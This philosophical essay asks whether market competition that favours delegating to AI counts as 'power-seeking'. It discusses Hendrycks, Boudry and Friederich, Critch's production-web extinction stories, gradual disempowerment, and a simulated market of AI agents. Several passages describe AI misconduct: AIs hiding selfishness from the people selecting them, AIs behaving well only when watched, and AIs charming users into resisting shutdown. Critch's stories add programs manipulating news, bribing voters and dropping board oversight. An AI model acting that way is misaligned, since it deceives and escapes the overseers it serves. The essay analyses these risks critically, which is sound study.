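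The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is suspicious of both types. In a 2009 book he called the agential view of evolution "something of a trap". He granted that it helps in some contexts, but thought that people who start to think in terms of little agents with agendas, even as a metaphor, find it hard to stop. They come to expect a plot behind every outcome, a habit that he and others call "Darwinian paranoia".

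Dennett replied in 2011 that Godfrey-Smith's strong disapproval had led him to expect "a parade of Bad Examples" of biologists misled by this way of thinking, but that he found none in the book. Veit (2021) thinks Dennett was unfair to Godfrey-Smith's arguments but right to ask for cases, and tries to supply some in *Agential thinking*.

One example comes from experiments with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium whose cells normally float separately in broth. Some mutants make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear that benefit from the oxygen without making the glue, and as they multiply, the mat falls apart. Biologists call them "cheats". But Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed that cells able to leave a doomed mat could help found new ones, like seeds. In a later experiment, groups whose life cycle included the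 cheats became fitter than groups under a regime that purged them. Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this idea harder to come up with, because it presents the cells as a problem to get rid of.

His other case involves *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that responds to starvation by forming clusters in which some cells survive as spores. One "cheating" strain couldn't make viable spores without a cooperative strain. In laboratory experiments, it undermined cooperation, then mutated into a new type that could survive alone and did better than its competitors. The biologist Corina Tarnita has suggested replacing "cooperators" and "cheats" with "producers" and "non-producers" so that researchers consider more hypotheses.

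These cases are suggestive but don't fully answer Dennett. Veit doesn't show that anyone thought of Rainey and Kerr's hypothesis earlier and dropped it because of the word. He also admits it is hard to tell whether the mistake was to think in terms of agents or to call these particular agents cheats. Both cases also involve type 1 thinking, so neither shows that anyone went wrong by treating selection itself as an agent.

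But "power-seeking" is at least as loaded a word as "cheat". Someone who thinks of the delegating economy as seeking AI control might never ask whether the same competition would hand decisions back to people if human-run firms became more profitable. Veit also describes a 1944 experiment in which adults watched a circle and two triangles move around a box and saw them as having intentions. If people can't help seeing goals in triangles, the fact that "the market wants" sounds natural is very weak evidence that the market wants anything.

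### What the process would be maximising

If selection is an agent, it should have a goal that we can state. The obvious candidate is average success, and in the delegating economy it fits perfectly. Average growth there is g + sx, where x is the delegating firms' share, g is the other firms' growth rate and s is the advantage of 0.05. Since x changes at the rate s·x(1 − x), average growth changes at the rate

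s·dx/dt = s²·x(1 − x)

This is never negative, so average growth always goes up. If human-run firms grow at 2% a year, the average starts at 2.05%, reaches 4.5% after 92 years and approaches 7%. The expression s²·x(1 − x) is also the variance of growth rates across the economy's capital, which makes this result a simple case of the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Roughly, the theorem is that selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the heritable variance in fitness.

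But it works out so neatly because no firm's growth depends on what other firms do. Suppose instead that firms compete in pairs for local customers, and each firm either advertises heavily or doesn't. If neither advertises, each earns 3. If only one does, it earns 5 and its rival earns 0. If both do, the advertisements cancel out and each earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more by advertising whatever its rival does, yet both earn more if neither advertises than if both do.

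Let p be the share of firms that advertise, and suppose firms meet at random and grow in proportion to what they earn. A firm that doesn't advertise earns 3(1 − p) on average, and one that does earns 5(1 − p) + p, or 5 − 4p. Advertisers are always ahead by 2 − p, so they keep spreading. The average across all firms is

(1 − p)·3(1 − p) + p·(5 − 4p) = 3 − p − p²

which falls as p rises.

| Share that advertise | Average for non-advertisers | Average for advertisers | Average for all firms |
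|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Selection lowers the population's average success from almost 3 to almost 1. Someone who assumed that selection maximises average success would wrongly predict at every step that advertisers die out. The result depends on who meets whom. If advertisers met only each other, they would earn 1 while the others earned 3, and advertising would disappear. So selection can raise or lower the average, which fits Okasha's conclusion, as Wilson reports it, that there is no general theoretical guarantee that selection maximises fitness.

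Gardner would not see this as a refutation, because he doesn't use Fisher's theorem to predict perfect adaptation. He thinks it shows what to treat as the agent (the individual organism) and what that agent's goal is. Here, treating the firms as agents that each aim at their own growth correctly predicts that they will advertise, but this is type 1 thinking.

A defender of type 2 could reply that average success was the wrong goal. Von Bülow, who argues against Dennett, offers a better one on his behalf, which is that Mother Nature "wants" organisms to reproduce better than the other members of their population. In the market, the goal would be relative success. That goal gives the right result in the prisoner's dilemma, because advertisers do better than non-advertisers in every row of the table.

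Relative success is an odd goal to attribute to the process as a whole, though, because the process can't increase the average relative success. When half the firms advertise, advertisers earn 0.75 more than the average and the others earn 0.75 less, so the average relative success is zero. It is zero in every other row too, because gains and losses relative to an average always cancel out. Only a particular firm or practice can gain relative success, so the goal seems to belong to the competitors.

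The defender may also seem to have changed the goal to fit the result, as with the lectern. The maze experiments suggest how much this freedom matters. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. Treating the triangle as a device gave a score of 64.5, where lower is better. Treating it as an agent gave 92.1 if its goal was fixed, but only 30.3 if its goal could change. An observer who allows changes of goal will therefore see an agent where a stricter observer sees a device.

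Orseau and colleagues limit this freedom by dividing the initial probability among all the goals they allow, so adding a goal lowers the initial probability of the others. They allowed four goals. If they had allowed about 3,800 equally likely goals, and the extra ones had explained the path badly, the agent description would have lost its lead even on the straight run to the magenta balloon.

The charge isn't entirely fair to relative success as a goal, which von Bülow takes to be the standard view among biologists put in terms of wants. Attributing this goal to selection isn't quite empty. Better-suited variants can lose through bad luck, so it is a real prediction that they will usually win in large populations over many generations. But anyone who understands selection would predict the same thing without mentioning a goal.

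Von Bülow adds that we don't need to attribute beliefs to Mother Nature. We need beliefs to predict people because people act on false ones, as when a driver presses the clutch thinking it is the brake. Selection can favour a worse trait for a while, perhaps because lightning happens to strike the animals with better eyesight, but over time such accidents even out. We can say that a trait was selected because it helped, and we never have to say that selection chose it because it mistakenly thought it would help.

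He also points out that selection makes predators better at catching prey while making prey better at escaping, which would be strange behaviour for a single agent with a single plan. He proposes a simpler "selection stance", in which we treat the process as a filter that keeps favouring some quality and whatever promotes it. We may still need to treat organisms as agents to work out what promotes it. The broken-wing trick, for example, makes sense only if we consider what the predator wants and expects. In the market, we may have to think hard about customers, managers and AI systems to see why delegation is profitable, but once we know how profitable it is, the filter is enough to explain why it spreads.

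### What "seeks power" would add to "favours faster growth"

Dennett's test for treating a lectern as an agent was whether the intentional stance predicts anything we couldn't already predict. For the delegating economy, the alternative to the intentional description is that the market favours whatever grows faster. In the original example, both descriptions predict the same direction of change, because firms differ only in delegation, which always speeds up growth. To compare them, we need a case where greater AI control doesn't bring faster growth.

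Suppose there are two kinds of AI software, one that makes a firm's decisions and one that only advises its managers. The firms using each kind start with 1% of all capital, and firms that use neither hold the other 98%. If both kinds add 5 percentage points to a firm's growth rate, the growth description predicts that both groups will expand at the expense of everyone else and stay equal in size. If the market sought AI control, the firms whose software makes the decisions should pull ahead of those that only take advice, but nothing in the example would make that happen.

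If the advisory software adds 6 points instead of 5, the ratio of the advised firms' capital to the delegating firms' capital grows as e^(0.01t), reaching about two and a half after 92 years. Eventually the advised firms, where people still make the decisions, have nearly all the capital. The growth description predicts this outcome, while "the market seeks AI control" predicts the opposite.

The growth description already covers cases where control is profitable, which may be common. If AI systems that make decisions can sign contracts faster or lock in suppliers, for example, the firms that delegate to them grow faster for that reason. Leaving aside how a market responds to disturbances, calling it power-seeking seems either to repeat the growth description or to give the wrong answer.

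Treating a selection process as an agent might still be useful to someone who doesn't know the growth rates. A regulator who expects the market to "look for" ways around a ban will often be right, even without knowing which firms will find them or how. But the regulator would do better to think of the market as looking for profit, because then they could also predict when firms will stop looking.

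The intentional stance can add to an explanation when firms or AI systems look ahead. If a delegating firm gives up profit this year to lobby against limits on AI control, its current growth rate won't explain why, but "it wants to keep control" might. By Dennett's standard, that would be a good reason to say that the firm seeks power, but not that the competition between firms does.

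## The view that behaviour, not motive, earns the label

Someone could also define "power-seeking" by effects rather than aims. A thing would then seek power if its behaviour increases its power, whatever goes on inside it. The delegating firms would qualify easily, since delegating increases their share of capital. Biologists have long defined another motive word, "selfish", in this way, and a well-known dispute over whether they should is a good guide to the benefits and drawbacks of doing the same with "power-seeking".

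### Selfish genes and jealous atoms

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection is best understood as a competition between genes. The philosopher Mary Midgley replied in *Gene-juggling* (1979) that "genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". She argued that most competition in nature doesn't involve competitive motives. Genes don't want anything, and even a robin that drives a rival off its territory just wants the place clear, without weighing the rival's claims against its own.

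Midgley accepted that scientists need metaphors, but thought they have to prune the misleading parts. Biologists, for example, talk about "mechanisms" in the body without implying that somebody invented them. She accused Dawkins of failing to cut conscious motive from his metaphor, and of using it to get from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish".

Dawkins's *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) answers that biologists define "selfish" by behaviour. An entity is selfish if it behaves in a way that raises its own chances of survival while lowering another's, and altruistic if it does the opposite. An oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded nearby saplings less. A biologist could work out when selection would favour such a tree, perhaps when the saplings were its relatives. Dawkins added that nobody objects when physicists say some particles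 have "charm", although particles can't be charming.

The definition lets biologists study bargains between animals that can't negotiate. Some small fish eat the parasites off larger fish, often swimming into their mouths to do it. The large fish could swallow the cleaner afterwards, but it usually doesn't. Each cleaner stays in one place, so a large fish that spares it can come back to be cleaned again. Dawkins says that the biologist works out the benefit of sparing the cleaner, and the fish doesn't need to.

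Dawkins was right that his claim made sense, because he had defined his term. Midgley attacked a theory he didn't hold, about the emotions of genes. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* cites the writer Andrew Brown, who usually sympathises with Midgley, among those who think she got the theory badly wrong.

Midgley's second attempt, *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), was much better. She apologised for her tone, accepted that biologists do use "selfish" this way, and asked whether they should. She thought a technical sense ought to be a narrower version of the ordinary one. The biologists' sense isn't, because the ordinary word is mainly about motive and doesn't pick out any fixed range of acts. Biologists could have said "self-replicating" or "competitive" instead. Physicists can safely use "charm" because nobody could read a sentence about quarks in the ordinary sense, but most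 sentences about selfish genes make sense both ways, and repeating the definition can't overcome readers' lifelong habit of using the ordinary meaning.

Her best evidence comes from *The Selfish Gene*, where Dawkins urges his readers to teach generosity "because we are born selfish". That doesn't follow from genes being selfish, since much of the book explains how selfish genes produce animals that make sacrifices for their young. If the person who wrote the definition made this mistake, his readers probably will too.

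"Power-seeking" is much more like "selfish" in "selfish gene" than like "charm" in particle physics. People can easily read "the market is seeking power" as an accusation, and many already believe something like it.

### Hendrycks's argument about AI

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks used a behavioural definition of selfishness in a 2023 paper arguing that natural selection will shape AI systems in ways people will not like.

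He starts with the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which he sees among militaries as well as companies. At first, people check an AI system's work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, they drop the checks to save time and give it vaguer tasks. A company whose AI has targeted its advertisements well for a year might simply tell it to plan the next campaign. Eventually the AI may have access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

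Hendrycks then argues that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for selection. There will be many AI systems, with different goals and abilities. New ones will resemble old ones, because developers modify earlier versions, reuse their designs and training data, or have new systems imitate them. And people will copy some systems more than others.

A system can spread because it is useful, because it merely seems useful, or because it is hard to remove. If a company could easily switch off one system but needs another for its daily operations, the second is more likely to survive. Loose rules can also help. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it does worse whenever breaking the law undetected would help. Hendrycks expects power-seeking to spread for a similar reason, because an agent with more influence and resources gets better results for its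 owners, and they keep using it.

Hendrycks describes the systems that win this competition as selfish, meaning that they spread their own information, often at the expense of others. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will probably eat them both. The fluke needs to get inside the animal, but it doesn't have to intend anything. Similarly, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish in his sense, even if it has no concept of humans.

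### What he calls power-seeking

Hendrycks doesn't redefine "power-seeking" in this way. Much like Carlsmith, he applies it to agents that "use their intelligence to gain power and influence" to achieve their goals. He also says that selfishness doesn't always lead to power-seeking. For example, an agent that hoards resources may spread less than one that gives some up to create others like itself, and elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker in places without predators.

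He usually calls selection a force or a pressure, and he doesn't call it selfish or power-seeking. He does write that evolutionary pressure "may try to subvert" safety measures, but his argument doesn't depend on this. He argues that selection favours AI agents that seek power. Favouring such agents doesn't make selection a power-seeker, just as favouring fast gazelles doesn't make it fast.

A behavioural definition is hard to apply to the process directly, because it is unclear what the process would gain. The growing share of capital belongs to the delegating firms, not to the competition between them. Competition might spread to new industries, but anyone who counts that as gaining power would have to explain what it can do there that it couldn't do before.

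Hendrycks also makes the kind of slip that worried Midgley. He says that selfishness needs no intent, but then writes that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". This claim about motives doesn't follow from his definition. An AI that puts bookkeepers out of work by being good at bookkeeping might be keen to cooperate with people, or might have no attitude to them.

### Wolves and cocker spaniels

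The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accuse Hendrycks of a different shift in meaning, in the term "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what decides which variants multiply, so it is easy to show that AI meets them. But the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes mostly from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, but it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

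Boudry and Friederich call something domesticated when people control its reproduction. That doesn't make it safe, because the result depends on what those people want. Some owners of fighting dogs want aggression, and an army might want lethal AI. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. GPT-4 was fully domesticated, because it didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

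Boudry and Friederich also discuss whether it makes sense to call genes selfish when people do the selecting. They consider it misleading, though not strictly wrong, to say that a cocker spaniel's genes cunningly manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. Similarly, in the delegating economy, a manager's wish for profit explains why she buys AI software, so it adds little to say that the software is seeking power over her firm.

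Hendrycks partly anticipated this objection. He thinks competition leaves breeders with little choice, so what they select mostly reflects the need to keep up. Suppose one manager in the delegating economy prefers a more docile AI system that lowers her firm's annual growth by a percentage point. After 92 years, her firm has about 40% of the capital it would otherwise have had. She chooses which AI to use, but the market also selects among managers like her.

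Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition can reward safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because regulators set standards and passengers avoid airlines with bad records. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because an AI's bad traits may stay hidden for years in a way that a plane crash cannot. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses than aircraft do and that its developers understand it less well.

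An AI that knew how people were selecting it could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich point out that it would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain the selfishness. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it isn't very reassuring, because training might produce selfish aims in some other way. They accept this and claim only that natural selection would not be the cause. They also agree that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral" and began copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

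### Which kind of selection AI faces now

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in PNAS that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports. They expect selection to favour cognitive ability, which could weaken human control. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they mention evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, and agents that reward or deploy themselves. They propose controls on replication. Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that the three seem to agree with him.

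AI development in 2025 and 2026 looks much more like breeding than like evolution in the wild, because developers decide which models to train, release and retire. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that even when AI systems design their successors, people will at first decide which ones get computing power. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive or sycophantic and gives it no desire to dominate.

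But breeders also get traits they didn't select. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 AI agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote.

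New agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced agents that went bankrupt. In a comparison group with no money, new agents with altered copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced two random agents each round. The researchers ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time. A lineage is all the agents whose prompts descend from one of the original 20.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Largest lineage's final share |
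|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

The market that charged for tokens did nothing to reward wrong answers, but it produced agents that were wrong 90% of the time. Agents that write less show less of their working, and so make more mistakes. None of them could have been gaming the rules, because nobody told them the rules or how they were doing. (The changes in the random group were too uneven across runs to be statistically significant.)

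Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they already knew were correlated, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real markets. But it makes Boudry and Friederich's position less comforting. If AI systems that take more control also tend to be cheaper or faster, buyers who care only about price and speed could end up with controlling systems. Whether that would count as selection for control is a separate question.

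Breeders also need to recognise the traits they want. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who repair or fund the AI systems whose behaviour they like. In the model, helping humans reduces an AI lineage's own reproduction. If people direct their support too inaccurately, selection favours no helpfulness, even among AI systems that can't recover from failures on their own. Dog breeders can usually tell which dogs bite, but AI developers may not be able to tell a helpful system from one that behaves well only when they are watching.

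### What the definition gains

A behavioural definition is attractive mainly because you can apply it without knowing what anything wants. Højmark and colleagues needed an elaborate experiment to measure a single motive, whereas anyone with the accounts can measure a firm's share of capital. This matters a lot for AI systems, whose behaviour their developers often can't explain. It also makes the hide-and-seek agents easy to classify. They gained control of the ramps by locking them, so they count as seeking control whether or not they planned to gain it.

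But effects can be hard to judge too. Midgley noted that how successful something looks in evolution depends on when you assess it. Similarly, a firm that grows slowly now in order to dominate its industry later would at first look like the opposite of a power-seeker.

People can also agree about what an AI does and still label it differently. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* treats pleasing users as the opposite of selfishness, but Hendrycks's examples of selfish behaviour include AIs so charming that users become attached to them and object to turning them off. Choosing between the two labels would require knowing whether the users end up worse off, which is often harder to find out than what the AI did.

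The connotations of "power-seeking" are a bigger problem. If a regulator hears that a market is power-seeking, she may expect it to hide and resist correction, as Carlsmith's power-seekers would, even though the label, as defined here, means only that somebody's share is growing. She could avoid the mistake by saying "power-gaining", which is at least as easy to measure and doesn't suggest a motive.

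### Weeds, languages and lucky prompts

A label based only on behaviour also covers too much. A weed takes light and soil from its neighbours and spreads across a field. A popular language becomes more useful with each new speaker, which attracts more speakers, and some of their children never learn their grandparents' language. If weeds and languages count as power-seeking, calling an AI system power-seeking does little to warn people about it.

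Hendrycks faces similar cases, because he lists languages, musical genres and car designs among the things that evolve by selection. He says they don't all threaten people, partly because many aren't agents. His definition of selfishness leaves out intent, but he still needs agency to explain why AI is more dangerous than a car design.

Someone who wants to keep the behavioural approach could add conditions, such as requiring that the behaviour caused the gain. In the version of the arithmetic experiment with random replacement, the largest lineage grew from 5% of the population to an average of 32% by luck, so this condition excludes it. The condition doesn't exclude the weed, or the lineage that reached 93% by giving short and mostly wrong answers.

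A better condition is that the thing must become able to do more than before, not merely spread. The AI researcher Alex Turner makes this precise by comparing actions according to the power that results from them. A weed that covers ten fields can't do anything in them that it couldn't do in one, and a language can't use its extra speakers to do anything new. The delegating firms still qualify, because they can spend their capital on almost anything.

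Unfortunately, a bakery that gets rich because people like its bread also qualifies. To exclude it, we could require that a power-seeker would have behaved differently if something else had brought it more power. A baker who would keep making bread even if property speculation offered far more money and influence would then not count, but one who would switch would. By this test, the delegating firms seek capital, since their managers copy whatever is profitable, but they don't seek AI control, which they would give up for higher profits.

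This last condition largely determines what counts as power-seeking, but it brings back much of the reliance on motive that the behavioural definition was supposed to avoid. Something that reliably switches to whatever gives it more power behaves just as an agent that wanted power would.

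## The view that such processes need a different name

Some of the people most worried about selection don't call it power-seeking. They think competition could end human control over the future, and that people who look only for a malicious actor may not notice this in advance. They instead use names such as "robust agent-agnostic process", which describes how the change happens, and "gradual disempowerment", which describes what it does to people.

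### A walk to a restaurant

The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who does what. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, and people can swap places without changing where the group ends up.

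Critch points out that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that person alone. He thinks some routes to human extinction may be similar, so that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company wouldn't be enough.

The example is a little awkward because everyone in the group wants to go to the restaurant, and it would be natural to say the group is seeking it. Critch's argument depends more on cases where a process keeps heading for an outcome that nobody involved is aiming at. His main case is an economy.

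### The production web

In Critch's story, technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers soon let the software run their staff directly, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. They become a "production web" that can operate without input from companies outside it. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

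At first people benefit because goods become very cheap. But regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even board members can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that their objectives threaten human survival, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

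Critch then retells the story with different details.

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Management first | Software replaces managers and then engineers, and the companies drop banks in favour of digital currencies. |
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers, and later versions decide what to build. |
| Banks adapt | Some banks automate to keep up. Governments demand more reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper. |
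| Software organisations | Programs that bargain for profit make deals with human companies, and most of the change takes little more than a year. |

All four versions end in extinction. They share a competitive pressure to produce, which Critch describes as a control loop. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to companies that don't, and this pushes the economy back toward automation.

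The four versions illustrate what Critch means by the term, but he wrote all of them, so their agreement is not evidence that a real economy would behave this way. The pressure could be weaker than he assumes, because a large company can stay inefficient for years and customers may object to automation. How well such processes survive disturbance is a separate question.

The idea also applies outside markets. In another of Critch's stories, two countries threaten each other with annihilation and rely on automated systems to detect an attack. A false alarm kills everyone, whether the machines retaliate by themselves or people retaliate because they have public instructions to do so. The agent-agnostic process here is the practice of deterring threats with threats.

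### Why Critch doesn't call them agents

Critch thinks that treating these processes as agents would cause "more confusion than it's worth". He writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, but he puts the word in quotation marks and warns readers not to anthropomorphise. He wants readers to look for causes other than the usual agents, and treating the market as another agent would partly defeat that purpose.

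Critch accepts explanations of events in terms of agents. If the production web destroyed humanity, one could truthfully say that many agents had contributed and none was mainly responsible, or that competitive pressure had gradually caused people to lose control. He compares these explanations to the chemistry and the biology of the human body, which don't contradict each other. He also thinks some agent-agnostic processes are good, and endorses a proposal for companies to compete to provide AI regulation.

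For readers who still want to think of such processes as agents, he offers an informal definition. It uses the idea of a Cartesian boundary, the line between an agent and its environment. An agent B counts as a robust agent-agnostic process running on other agents, its hosts, if:

- B's boundary cuts across the boundaries of the hosts, and
- B tends to keep functioning if you interfere with one of the hosts.

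In the delegating economy, B might include the investment decisions of thousands of firms but not their holiday parties. B would also have to survive the loss of any one firm, which seems plausible. But the definition only covers whether something that is already an agent is also an agent-agnostic process. It doesn't specify what would make a market an agent, so showing that a market is one would still require an argument like Dennett's.

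### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's story doesn't explain why the economy ever served people. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain this, for states and cultures as well as markets. They think these systems serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

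In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. (These are two ways of dividing the same total, so they don't need to add to 100%.) People have money to spend largely because their work is useful. If AI does the work instead, companies no longer need to pay people, and people have less money to influence what companies make.

States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to today's "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources like oil and so depend less on their citizens. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing would have less reason to listen to voters.

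Even culture has had a safeguard of this kind, because an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. If AI systems can keep spreading an ideology, it can survive without healthy human followers.

Using one system to correct another may not help. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. This would replace their lost wages, but they would then depend on a state that doesn't need their work or taxes.

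Kulveit and colleagues think all this could happen without a power grab, even if every AI system did what its users asked, because the users would be responding to the incentives around them. The usual worry about a misaligned AI is instead that it disobeys or misunderstands its users.

In one of the most extreme scenarios in "Gradual Disempowerment", states become "totalitarian, self-serving entities" that optimise for their own persistence and power. If states can be agents, as List and Pettit think, this sounds a lot like power-seeking. The term "gradual disempowerment" covers both this scenario and an economy in which nobody wants control, because it describes what people lose, not why.

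*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a reason to prefer a name like this. It argues that even without competition, a single AI system pursuing human welfare could rationally leave people with formal authority that no longer has any force. If competition and a lone planner can both produce this result, perhaps we should worry about the result itself.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. The assumption matters less once AI has a lasting advantage. In the worked example, the delegating firms overtake the others even though their advantage never grows. But the argument of Kulveit and colleagues also depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in most of their roles, which does require it to keep improving.

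### Would loyal AI systems abandon their owners?

Paul Christiano, who had earlier warned about influence-seeking patterns, was not convinced by the production web. In an exchange with Critch, he asked why the companies would stop benefiting their shareholders if the AI systems inside them were trying to benefit shareholders. He agreed that competition would make companies automate, produce a lot and save a lot, but argued that a loyal company could do all of this and still let its owners decide how to use the proceeds. If oxygen were running out, its AI chief executive should put as much effort into securing oxygen as other systems put into building factories.

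Christiano saw two ways to explain what happens in the story. The AI systems might be misaligned in the ordinary sense, perhaps because someone who wanted production for profit had delegated to a system that wanted production for its own sake. Or some new agent, spread across many companies, might have goals that no single company shared, but Critch hadn't described this agent or explained where it came from. Competition alone wouldn't explain it, because competition rewards companies for producing, not for valuing production above everything else.

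Critch answered that the companies fail to bargain with each other. At first, an AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board still tells it to stop. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but they never reach an agreement.

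Christiano replied that a system that keeps him happy with each decision, while drifting further from what he really wants, is a central example of misalignment. Their disagreement here is partly about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so an AI can be aligned enough to stay in use while its decisions get steadily worse for its owners, whereas Christiano calls the same AI misaligned.

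This reflects a disagreement about how much it costs to care about people. Christiano thinks it costs very little. He imagines an economy where the average person saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95% and spends the rest. He estimates that this person's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy grew 10,000-fold.

Even that may be too pessimistic. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, someone who saves a fraction r becomes richer by a factor of 10,000^(r/0.99) over the same period.

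| Fraction saved | Growth in wealth | How much of their original share they keep |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | about 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 75% | about 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |

Someone who saves 95% of their income loses less than a third of their share of the economy. Christiano thinks that keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of a rich economy's income, which would put them near the top of the table. If it took half their income, they would end up with almost no share, although they would still be about a hundred times richer than before.

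Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about an earlier period, when ignoring human values might be a bigger advantage. He thought that entities with no plan for their resources except "acquire more resources" tend to outcompete those that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children.

Christiano asked why entities that only want more power would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest patiently and spend later. Critch replied that the easiest way for those people to gain influence is often to copy or fund such entities. The entities would then become common, and they could cooperate easily because their values are simple and shared.

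Christiano gave a strong answer to this. If American and Chinese widget makers both cared only about making widgets, the American ones would share their best methods with the Chinese ones. They would then make less money than American companies that charge for their methods, and competition would eliminate them. So the competition that is supposed to produce these entities seems to put them at a disadvantage when they cooperate. Critch pointed out that two companies could still agree to charge each other less when both would gain, but companies with other goals could do that too.

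Another participant, Carl Shulman, argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and would want to if their own AI advisers honestly warned them of extinction. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance to two or more cultures gradually losing control of their technology this century by giving it up until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single power. By 2024 he was much more pessimistic, and Kulveit and colleagues quote him as giving a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction.

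Christiano conceded that well-aligned AI systems aren't automatically good at bargaining, and that better coordination would help. Critch conceded that the companies in his story were misaligned in Christiano's sense, and said he should have made the bargaining failure clearer. He still thought each part of the production web could satisfy the people who dealt with it while the whole was bad for humanity.

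Christiano seems right that the story needs more than competition. An economy in which AI systems do nearly everything could make people very rich or kill them, depending partly on whether those systems keep serving their owners. But Kulveit and colleagues show that loyalty to owners wouldn't protect everyone, because someone who owns no shares and can no longer earn a wage gets nothing from a company that is perfectly loyal to its shareholders.

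### Whether this brings seekers back in

Critch calls the entities he expects to win "power-maximizing". He says that a culture of this kind would have an incentive to trick other cultures into thinking it won't take over. So his argument does include power-seekers, but as products of the competition.

Agents that seek power also appear in his fastest version of the production web. The bargaining programs run anonymous news sites that release information strategically, and they give homeowners free cars and yachts so that they won't push for regulation. Armed drones visit some heads of state. Carlsmith would readily call this power-seeking. Nothing so blatant happens in the slower versions, but humanity still dies out.

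"Agent-agnostic" means that the outcome doesn't depend much on which agents carry out the steps. The process can still involve agents, including ones that seek power, but Critch's stories suggest that the outcome may not depend on whether they do.

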